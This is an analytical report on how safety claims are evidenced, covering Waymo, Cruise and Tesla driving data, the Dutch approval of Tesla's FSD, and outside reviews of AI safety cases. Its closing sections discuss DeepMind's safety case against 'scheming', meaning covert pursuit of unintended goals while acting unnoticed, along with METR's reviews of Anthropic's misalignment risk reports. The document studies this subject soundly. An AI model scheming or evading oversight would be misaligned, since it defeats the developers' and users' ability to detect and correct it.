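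The school district in Austin, Texas, collected its own evidence with bus cameras that film vehicles passing illegally. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that by 20 November the district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars, five of them after the company wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some cars hadn't received the fix yet, so those five violations don't show that it failed. Waymo refused the district's request to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, and when it announced the recall in December, it said it believed the fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

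The violations continued, and the district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, has published a preliminary account of one from 12 January, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

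The update may have fixed the fault it was written for, while cars still passed buses for another reason. The January error happened when a car asked for help and a person gave the wrong answer. A test of the corrected software alone could easily have missed this, but the cameras recorded the outcome whatever the cause.

Five human drivers passed the same bus, so the incident is consistent with a claim that Waymo's cars treat school buses better than people do. It does refute a claim that the update had solved the problem. Because no crash occurred, the incident would not count against Waymo in any of its injury figures. Passing a stopped bus is a surrogate measure for hitting a child, and here it revealed a danger that years of crash data might have missed.

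In November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first inquiry with a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix was complete. The query is not a finding against Waymo, which says it has received no citations since March.

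Outsiders know that Waymo's software fix didn't eliminate its cars' school bus violations, but they can't calculate how much it reduced the rate. The period after the fix was far longer than the eight weeks before it, and Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled. Nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars encountered, which is needed to calculate the rate. NHTSA's filing also marks the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

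### Incomplete accounts and missing data

A company can give an incomplete account of an event even when its car recorded it fully. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

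Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that Cruise staff had tried to show officials the full video but had not pointed out the dragging. It also found that poor internet connections had interrupted some of the showings. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. If regulators had received the raw video automatically, they would not have depended on what Cruise chose to mention.

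When NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance in April 2024, it found that Tesla did not know about some crashes involving the system, including severe ones. Tesla could receive crash data only if the car had a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna. The data it received mostly covered crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and NHTSA calculated that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

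This gap can make a fleet look much safer than human drivers when it isn't. Suppose a fleet crashes as often as human drivers, but its owner learns of only the 18% of crashes in which an airbag deploys. If the owner compares those with all police-reported human crashes, the fleet appears 82% safer. Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes is also 82%, but Waymo has to report even minor contact, and it compares its injury and airbag crashes with human crashes of the same type.

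Sometimes the regulator has the data but nobody else can use them. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025, in Florida and Arizona. In each, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 had stopped in a live freeway lane, another vehicle hit it from behind, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla's reports to NHTSA confirm that a driver assistance system was engaged, but Tesla had the crash descriptions, the software version and the system's permitted operating area blacked out as confidential business information.

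The public versions of Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA omit the crash description and the software version, which are the details an outsider would need most. Without the description, outsiders can't tell whether the system or the driver stopped the car, and without the version, owners can't tell whether their own cars run the same software. Tesla may have good reason to hide design details from competitors, and NHTSA can still act on the full reports. But a buyer checking Tesla's claims against the public record can count these crashes without learning anything about their cause. The Dutch authority that approved a newer Tesla system in 2026 also sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

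### When the diagnosis comes late or never

A car crash is usually obvious within seconds, but a hospital may not learn for days that its stroke tool missed a bleed, and may never find out if the patient recovers or goes to another hospital. Doctors examine the scans the tool flags closely and have less reason to recheck the rest, so the bleeds it misses are less likely to be recorded than the ones it detects.

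Treatment can hide whether a warning was correct. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the hospital may record the alert as a false alarm. A model whose alerts helped prevent many cases could therefore look less accurate in operating data than one whose alerts staff ignored.

Hospitals can watch surrogate measures in the meantime, such as the share of scans that the tool flags. At the earlier rates of 90% detection and 1% false alarms, the stroke tool flags about 5.5% of all scans in a hospital where 5% show bleeding. If an update cut its detection rate to 70%, it would flag about 4.5%, and the hospital could notice the drop within weeks. But the flagged share would fall just as far if the detection rate stayed at 90% and bleeding fell to 3.9% of scans. To find out which change caused the drop, the hospital has to pay a specialist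 to re-read a random sample of unflagged scans, and check which patients came back.

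## The Dutch approval of Tesla's driver assistance system

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in Europe to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, for public roads. The software steers, accelerates and brakes in cities as well as on motorways, while the driver watches the road and stays legally responsible. RDW has defended its decision with test data from Tesla, its own tests, and the record of Dutch cars since the approval. These are the three sources that can strengthen a supplier's case, but RDW has published very few results from any of them.

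Drivers may take their hands off the wheel. RDW says sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take over. If a driver keeps ignoring the warnings, the system becomes temporarily unavailable.

### An exemption that other countries can adopt

European rules allow hands-free assistance only on motorways. FSD also works on city streets and country roads, and can start manoeuvres itself. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), lists other departures from the rules. For example, the car may follow the speed of surrounding traffic when it cannot determine the speed limit with certainty.

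Tesla therefore needed an exemption under Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, which covers new technology that doesn't fit existing rules. The applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as the current rules require. If a national authority agrees, it grants a provisional approval for its own country, which other member states may recognise. To make the approval valid across the EU, the same authority applies to the European Commission, and the member states vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. At least 15 of the 27, representing 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour.

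The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels campaign group, objects to how much depends on one country's decision. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) explains that if the committee votes yes, the Commission must bring the general rules into line with the exemption. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the amended rules. The committee meets in private, and outside experts have no formal way to take part.

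Few other regulators have spent 18 months testing the system, as the Dutch regulator RDW did, so they rely on its work. Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation, found that they were relying heavily on the Dutch research to decide their votes. By December, eleven other EU countries had authorised the system, according to NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026). An approval based on the Dutch file adds little to RDW's, so a buyer may be wrong to count these as twelve separate judgements.

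The procedure also means that RDW, which judged the system, now has to argue for it in Brussels. RDW would be embarrassed if the other countries found a serious fault.

### What Tesla and RDW each contributed

RDW gave its fullest account in June, after members of parliament questioned the approval. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, Tesla supplied data from test cars that had used FSD in Europe, along with data from recent Tesla models without it. RDW checked how Tesla had collected it all and whether the data were complete, verifiable and accurate. RDW's data experts then reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

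RDW also carried out more than 1,000 test runs with its own equipment. Testing took more than 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, and included busy city traffic and extreme weather.

RDW mentions 1.8 million kilometres of European driving in the same passage. Its testers can't have driven most of that distance, because covering it in 3,000 hours would require an average speed of 600 km/h. At a more plausible 50 km/h, they would have covered about 150,000 kilometres. Tesla's cars probably drove nearly all the rest.

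The audit could catch errors in Tesla's records, but only the test runs added new driving in which RDW's staff could have seen the car fail. If all 1,000 runs had gone well and had resembled ordinary driving, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 in 1,000 runs. That would be good evidence against common faults, such as regularly missing red lights, but almost no evidence about fatal crashes. RDW hasn't published the pass marks or the number of failures, so outsiders can't do even this calculation properly.

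### The American crash figures

In June 2026, Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* reported that Tesla had used invalid comparisons to promote FSD to regulators. Tesla sent RDW a link to its safety report in November 2024. After the Dutch approval, it claimed in a presentation sent to Swedish regulators that cars using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver.

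Tesla had counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off, but compared them with an American rate that includes much milder crashes. It had also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older. Both choices make FSD look safer. The presentation also included a claim that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives, a figure based on replacing every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles, with an FSD-equipped Tesla.

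RDW replied that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics". The transport minister, Vincent Karremans, told parliament the same and refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*).

RDW's statements about Tesla's data don't quite match. Sterling's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval* reported RDW as saying that it had not relied on data submitted by Tesla. A day later, NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reported that RDW had relied on Tesla's data in part. The most likely explanation is that RDW meant the American statistics the first time and the European test data the second.

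Norway's road authority provides some support for this. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that the authority has seen the data RDW shared with other regulators, and said they are "not the same as what Tesla publishes on its website". The authority has also told drivers that Tesla's published figures make the cars look safer than the regulators' data do. The bad comparisons therefore discredit Tesla's lobbying more than they discredit the Dutch approval. They may have had more influence elsewhere. A Greek regulator who favoured approval cited a large fall in accidents in data from across the Atlantic, though the ministry wouldn't say whether the data were Tesla's.

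Even sound American figures would be of limited use, because RDW says the European and American versions of FSD are not comparable. This also weakens one of ETSC's objections. In April, ETSC pointed to two open American investigations of FSD, one into whether it detects when its cameras can't see properly, and one into traffic violations such as running red lights. Neither investigation is evidence that the European version has the same faults. But both versions come from one company and probably have much in common, so RDW had reason to test for those faults. ETSC wrote to ask RDW how far it had taken the investigations into account.

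### Professional drivers and ordinary owners

Tesla's European comparison has a different weakness. For the October investigation, seven traffic-safety researchers examined the studies that Tesla had sent to regulators across Europe. Tesla had compared FSD cars driven by its professional engineering drivers with Teslas driven by ordinary owners, so any smoother driving in the first group could be due to the drivers rather than the software.

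The FSD cars had also covered too little distance for Tesla to compare crashes, so it used surrogate measures, including honking, indicator use, sudden acceleration or braking, automatic emergency braking and hard cornering. The researchers thought hard braking could be a reasonable stand-in for crash risk, although its link to crash rates isn't well established. They considered honking and indicator use poor stand-ins.

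RDW similarly describes its own comparison as one between test cars with FSD and recent Teslas without it. Using only recent models addresses the complaint about older cars, but not the differences between drivers. Owners could not use FSD in Europe before the approval, so Tesla's staff presumably drove most of the test cars. RDW may have adjusted for this in its unpublished analysis, but it declined to comment to Reuters on Tesla's European data.

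Tesla could record every event correctly and still compare the wrong groups, so an audit of its records would not solve the problem. A fairer test would have the same professional drivers cover the same routes with the system on and then off, though it would not show how ordinary owners behave.

### Who shaped the tests, and who can see them

Reuters also obtained hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and European regulators. According to Claims Journal, Tesla repeatedly asked RDW to make its examination less intensive and had some success in setting the terms and methods of the tests. In their replies, RDW staff often referred to "shared" or "mutual" objectives. Five experts on automated vehicle regulation read the exchanges for Reuters and raised concerns about RDW's impartiality.

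RDW answered that it assesses all manufacturers objectively and independently, and that contact with them is a routine part of the work. It has a point, because it could hardly have understood FSD without Tesla's help. The American regulator of the 737 MAX, by comparison, had plenty of authority but knew too little about the aircraft. Before the approval, RDW had spoken openly of a "joint intensive testing programme".

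But explaining a system to a regulator is different from choosing the tests it must pass. If Tesla persuaded RDW to drop a difficult test, passing the others is weaker evidence that the system is safe. How much Tesla's requests weakened the approval depends on which ones RDW granted, and on whether RDW would have changed those tests anyway for good technical reasons.

The test file could settle much of this, but RDW has not released it. In April 2025, a Tesla employee asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a certain document, and said Tesla could provide no more information until this was clear. RDW pointed out that manufacturers can ask for exemptions from disclosure. It told Reuters that it protects trade secrets on its own initiative and has withheld nothing at Tesla's request. Regulators in six countries, including Germany, Norway and Denmark, also cited trade secrets when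 they refused to release data on FSD.

Tesla may need to keep its design secret, but competitors would probably learn little from the number of test runs in which a driver had to intervene. Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds who has helped to write European rules on automated driving, saw no reason why details of the testing and FSD's performance couldn't be public. RDW did not explain to Reuters how publishing those details would reveal a secret.

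Other regulators can see at least part of the file, so the secrecy doesn't remove every check. But it excludes outside researchers, who have no stake in the approval and who found the faults in Tesla's published statistics.

### What 24 million kilometres can show

In June, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval, "without any relevant incidents". That is about 600 kilometres per car in roughly eight weeks, which is low for ordinary car use, so the total may include only driving with the system switched on. RDW's statement doesn't specify whether it does, or define a relevant incident.

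Sterling reports that Tesla had published its own count a week earlier, claiming 23.6 million kilometres up to 5 June, with no collisions on motorways and three on smaller roads. RDW could not immediately confirm these figures. If both accounts are right, RDW did not consider the three collisions relevant. They may have been minor, or other drivers may have caused them. Still, a reader of RDW's statement alone would not learn that there had been any collisions.

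Suppose the cars had no fatal crashes in those 24 million kilometres. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper limit on their death rate is then 125 per billion kilometres. The Dutch rate for all traffic is roughly five per billion vehicle-kilometres, so the record can't rule out a system up to 25 times as deadly as ordinary traffic. Here is how often cars would get through 24 million kilometres without a death at different true rates:

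| True death rate | Chance of no deaths in 24 million km |
|---|---|
| Same as Dutch traffic | 89% |
| Twice as high | 79% |
| Ten times as high | 30% |
| 25 times as high | 5% |

If the cars' death rate equals the Dutch average, a record without deaths is only about 1.1 times as likely as it would be if their rate were twice the average. Showing with 95% confidence that their death rate is below the Dutch average would take about 600 million kilometres without a death.

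At the end of November, RDW said it had still recorded no relevant incidents that required it to intervene. San Vicente (2026) reported this in *« Pas d'incidents pertinents »* under a headline about 24 million kilometres, but that figure dates from June. If Dutch drivers had kept up their early pace, they would have driven nearly 100 million kilometres by the end of November. That distance without a death would lower the upper limit on the death rate to about six times the Dutch rate. The November statement seems weaker than the one in June, since an incident can be relevant without requiring the regulator to intervene.

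RDW could learn much more than a total from the monthly reports that Tesla must send it. European rules require these reports only once a year, but RDW has raised the frequency for now. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla must also report safety-critical incidents. Because Tesla writes the reports, RDW would learn most by comparing them with police and insurance records.

### What an attentive driver hides

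The fleet's record depends on both the software and the drivers. Traficom calls the driver's monitoring and intervention the system's "primary means of risk management". A good record could therefore come from software that rarely makes dangerous mistakes, or from drivers who are good at correcting them.

Suppose FSD makes one mistake every 100,000 kilometres that would cause a crash if the driver didn't intervene, and drivers catch 99% of these mistakes (the figures are invented). Over 24 million kilometres, there would be 240 such mistakes and two or three crashes. Software that made ten times as many of these mistakes would have the same number of crashes if drivers caught 99.9% of them. The number of times drivers took over would help distinguish these cases, but NodoZone notes that RDW's November update didn't include it.

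By the same arithmetic, a good record could deteriorate without any change to the software. If drivers grew bored and caught only 95% of the mistakes, there would be 12 crashes instead of two or three. ETSC expects something like this, because people supervise a system less well the more capable it appears. RDW relies on the car's continuous monitoring of the driver to prevent this. ETSC accepts that monitoring reduces the problem but says monitoring can't eliminate it.

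The first eight weeks are probably a poor test of this disagreement, since the owners were still getting used to the system.

Traficom notes that taking over the steering can be physically difficult. A driver whose hands are off the wheel has to move them back first, perhaps while the system is turning it, and some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel. FSD reacts faster than a person in some situations, so the driver may need to anticipate a mistake rather than respond to it.

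### From "safer than" to "at least as safe as"

RDW weakened its main safety claim between April and June. In April it said that strict driver monitoring made FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June it gave the same reason but called the system "at least as safe as" the others. Reuters noted the difference in August and said RDW had provided no data to support either version.

The change in wording could be a retreat under criticism, or it could be a correction, because "at least as safe" is close to the legal test for an exemption and RDW never had to show that FSD was safer. The new wording is easier to defend, but outsiders without the file can't check it any better than the old one.

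Both versions compare FSD with other assistance systems, such as the hands-free motorway systems from BMW and Ford, and not with a careful person driving unaided. Tesla's central claim in its European campaign, that FSD prevents fatal crashes, is much stronger, and RDW's approval could be correct without supporting it. All seven researchers told Reuters that Tesla's study provides no evidence for the claim.

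### Three days on Belgian roads

Johanna.be, a Belgian organisation that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, has tested FSD without data from Tesla or RDW. In July, it drove about 400 kilometres with the system over three days. *特斯拉FSD在欧洲引发质疑* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story, reports that the car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. It also tried to overtake cyclists on streets where this is illegal.

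The average speed is hard to interpret by itself. At the time, drivers could set FSD to exceed the limit by up to 50%, which would allow 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, so a speeding car might only have been following its settings. The display is clearer evidence of a fault, because it often showed a limit of 50 km/h even though the system had recognised the 30 km/h signs beside the road.

A supervising driver is supposed to catch this sort of error. Showing the wrong speed limit on the screen makes that harder, because the driver then relies on the same wrong limit as the software.

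A spokesman for the Flemish transport department, which had approved FSD, replied that the system keeps learning and adapting, and that drivers remain fully responsible. Drivers' responsibility for fines doesn't mean that FSD reads speed limits correctly. Tesla published a study in September saying that cars using FSD don't speed excessively and keep pace with surrounding traffic. This could be true even if the cars exceed the limit on streets where most people speed.

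Three days of driving around Brussels can't show how often FSD misreads speed limits across Europe, but they were enough to reveal a frequent fault. Although Johanna.be is a campaign group, it also reported favourable results, describing the system as careful and polite around pedestrians and cyclists. It sent its findings to RDW and the Flemish department and asked both to reconsider their approvals.

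### The doubts of other regulators

Sweden's Transport Administration objected to the same speed setting. According to GoAuto (2026), it advised voting against approval unless Tesla removed the feature, arguing that systematic speeding by automated systems undermines the law and the expected safety benefits. The Swedish Transport Agency, a separate body that handles approvals, raised its concerns with Tesla and RDW, including at a two-hour meeting on 4 June.

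Traficom learned that the setting existed because the system sometimes fails to identify the speed limit, and without some flexibility the car might then drive too slowly. Tesla also argued that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic. Traficom accepted that any driver can speed in any car, but noted that speeding is very common in Finland and asked whether the Dutch assessment had considered cars going unusually fast for their surroundings.

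Traficom was also concerned about overtaking on two-way roads with bends and hills, which are common in Finland. Tesla warns in its manual that the system doesn't work at its best on sharply curving roads. Traficom still described its overall view as positive and said FSD often made safer decisions than a human driver.

*Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system* (Vimal, 2026) reports that Finland recognised the Dutch approval in November. This recognition is better evidence than a quick one would be, because Traficom had identified specific faults that could have led it to refuse. France's transport minister said in July that the country would not approve FSD in its current form, citing speeding and inadequate driver monitoring.

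### Which parts corroborate Tesla's case

RDW's test runs are the best corroboration of Tesla's data, because RDW's staff took part and could have reported a failure. The rest of the evidence adds less, or supports a narrower claim:

| Evidence | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Tesla's European test data | The supplier's own evidence, probably from professional drivers |
| RDW's audit and statistical review | A check on Tesla's records and arithmetic, with no new driving |
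| RDW's 1,000 test runs | Corroboration, but nobody outside can judge how strong |
| 24 million km in the Netherlands | Evidence against very frequent serious crashes with a driver supervising |
| Approvals by other countries | Little where regulators relied on RDW, more where they investigated specific doubts |
| The Belgian test | Evidence against reliable reading of speed limits |

The approval deserves some weight. RDW had 18 months, its own equipment and the power to refuse approval, and a system with frequent, obvious faults would probably not have passed every stage. The published evidence makes it reasonable to believe that FSD can handle most ordinary driving when an attentive person supervises it. The evidence doesn't establish that ordinary owners will stay attentive, or that the system reduces deaths.

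Outsiders also can't tell how many test runs failed, whether RDW corrected for the skill of Tesla's drivers, which tests it changed at Tesla's request, or how often Dutch owners have to take over. Any of these facts could greatly raise or lower a careful reader's confidence.

RDW's tests may also soon be out of date. The Next Web (2026) reports that RDW approved version 2026.3.6 a day after Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced a version 15 built on a model with ten times as many parameters.

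### The November changes and the vote

On 3 November, RDW approved several changes that Tesla had requested. The most important change lowered the maximum margin over the speed limit that drivers can set from 50% to 10%, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) adds that the setting now returns to zero whenever the car starts. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. RDW judged that the changes would not make the system drive worse, and left the original approval document unchanged. Two weeks later, RDW approved further limits, including a requirement to keep hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, according to San Vicente's *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (2026).

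Germany had required the new name and the 10% limit before it would vote in favour, and Sweden, France and ETSC had criticised the old speed setting. The countries that withheld approval therefore probably did more to change the product than those that quickly accepted the Dutch decision.

The lower limit doesn't solve the problem that Johanna.be found. If the car reads a 30 zone as 50, a driver who allows it an extra 10% could still be driving at 55. To fix that, Tesla would have to improve how the system identifies speed limits, and somebody would have to repeat the Belgian test on the new version.

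The EU committee has discussed the system at two meetings without voting. *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the committee's next meeting has moved from 1 December to 15 December. The draft agenda mentions a possible vote for the first time, according to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026). Twelve countries, including the Netherlands, have already authorised the system, and Tesla needs 15. There is also a population requirement, which makes Germany's vote especially valuable.

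Even so, a vote on 15 December is not certain. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the Commission confirmed in early December that Tesla must make further safety changes before it can get EU-wide approval. Matta reports in *Tesla FSD* that Musk still hopes for approval before the end of the month.

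## Outside reviews of AI developers' safety cases

Tesla had to persuade a regulator before European drivers could use its system, but developers of general-purpose AI models, such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic, mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. Their decisions matter to hospitals, carmakers and power companies because suppliers have begun to build products on these models. A manufacturer that puts one of them into a medical device can't inspect how it was developed, much like the "software of unknown provenance" in the medical software standard.

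These developers have begun to borrow safety cases and outside review from safety-critical industries. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its argument about misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) as eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, much like an assurance case. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review that assessment, which can at best catch slips. Outsiders have reviewed both companies' safety arguments, with very different levels of access.

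### Six reviewers and a published safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main claim is that the model cannot cause severe harm by "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that a model could cause such harm only if it could act unnoticed as well as the best humans can and had a basic awareness of its own situation. It then uses test results to argue that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities.

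*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six outsiders reviewed the safety case. They came from City St George's, University of London, and two groups that work on AI risk, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and SaferAI. Together they knew safety engineering, machine learning and AI policy, though some had never worked on a safety case before. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

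The reviewers worked almost entirely from published documents. DeepMind explained what it meant by the main claim before the review started, and could comment on a draft near the end. In the main text, the reviewers thank DeepMind for the explanation but report no reply to their criticisms.

After reading the safety case separately, the reviewers checked its scope and logic, wrote their own description of the system, and worked out how it might cause harm. They then challenged the evidence and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment. They set out to show that the model was unsafe, to offset the tendency of safety case writers to look for supporting evidence.

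Much of what they needed was missing:

| What the reviewers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| The decision that the case supports | Unclear whether DeepMind used it to approve the model or wrote it as research |
| A definition of severe harm | None, so they used their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident |
| The system | Unclear whether the claim covers the model alone or also its tools and memory |
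| The setting | "Internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind's staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees |
| How long the case stays valid | No account of what behaviour would make it invalid |
| An analysis of hazards | Not published, if it exists |

The gaps in the information about the system and its setting are serious, because a model that drafts documents for a research team can do far less damage than the same model with access to the software behind Google Search or Android.

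The reviewers also dispute the argument itself. DeepMind assumes that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and infers that an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers cite two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

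CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so it doesn't refute the assumption as they defined it. Both events were also mistakes, whereas DeepMind's safety case is about deliberate harm. Still, if ordinary controls let a mistake of that size through, DeepMind needs to explain why they would stop a deliberate act. The only explanation the reviewers found was a short analogy with human employees.

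The reviewers also judged that DeepMind's test results moderately support the narrow claim that Gemini does poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use. They gave no likelihood ratios, because the tests overlap and the probabilities would be too subjective. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that doing so forced them to examine it carefully, but that the outputs were not directly useful.

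Something missing from the published paper may still exist inside DeepMind, so the gaps the review found are much better evidence about the published case than about the company. Reviewers looking for faults would have found some even in a sound case, so the number of objections is weak evidence that this one is unsound. But anyone can check each objection against the published text.

The reviewers concluded that their method works, but one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped invent it. They also described the safety case as unusually explicit and thought its gaps reflected the state of the field more than any failing specific to DeepMind.

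The review appeared in April 2026, ten months after the date on Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, the developer's published description of the model. That was too late to influence the decision to release the model, though the review could still improve later safety cases. The reviewers think closer contact with the developer could have saved effort, because they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before going further.

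### Why tests of the model are not enough

The reviewers' broadest objection is that tests of a model aren't enough to justify deploying it if it could cause severe harm. A test shows how one version behaved at one time. Aviation, car, nuclear and medical device companies also have to provide evidence about their working practices, and the reviewers want the same from AI developers.

In the stroke tool example, the hospital can't learn from the supplier's figure of 950 in 1,000 whether anyone changed the software afterwards, whether the people who labelled the scans were competent, or whether an engineer who found a fault could have delayed the launch. It would need the supplier's change-control records, which show who altered the product, when, and what they retested, as well as evidence of staff training and of who can stop a release.

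Suppose there is a 20% chance that the tool on sale differs so much from the tested version that the test is irrelevant to it. With the earlier figures for the supplier's test, a pass then raises the hospital's confidence from 50% to 76%, instead of 83%. Good change-control records could bring it back up to 83%, but repeating the test on the old version could not.

This matters more for a general-purpose model, because the developer may update it on its own computers while customers are using it, and customers may connect it to untested tools. But evidence about the organisation is indirect, because a careful company can still build an unsafe product. The practice of older industries is a reason to require both kinds of evidence, but it doesn't show how much the evidence about the organisation adds.

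### METR's work at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and imprecise questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

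METR accepted the conclusion for other reasons, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Its review is more useful to a reader than simple approval because METR rejected part of Anthropic's support for the claim and added evidence that did not come from Anthropic.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of Anthropic's case using only the company's internal August report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

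A company's right to veto publication doesn't by itself make a favourable review less credible, provided readers know how many reviews the company commissioned. But a veto can keep an unfavourable review from appearing, and it gives reviewers a reason to soften their criticism.

Anthropic changed its terms that month, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access like an employee's and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic also said evaluators should have relevant expertise, hold no shares in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

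METR used its greater access to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The data therefore still came from Anthropic, though METR could question the people who produced them.

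Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

### The August risk report

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. According to Brinsa, in the public version of the August report, Anthropic described the research speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

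METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence may have been literally true, but it understated the pace and the company's doubt.

The wording mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

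The DeepMind reviewers could not have made a discovery like this, because they had no private version to compare. The discovery is also some of the best evidence that METR was willing to contradict the company that gave it access.

### A conclusion without its evidence

METR's main assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Readers therefore cannot see evidence that METR saw. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

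The published evidence supports a weaker conclusion than METR's. A reader relying on it alone could conclude that progress had sped up, but not that its pace had doubled. The evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, on which progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

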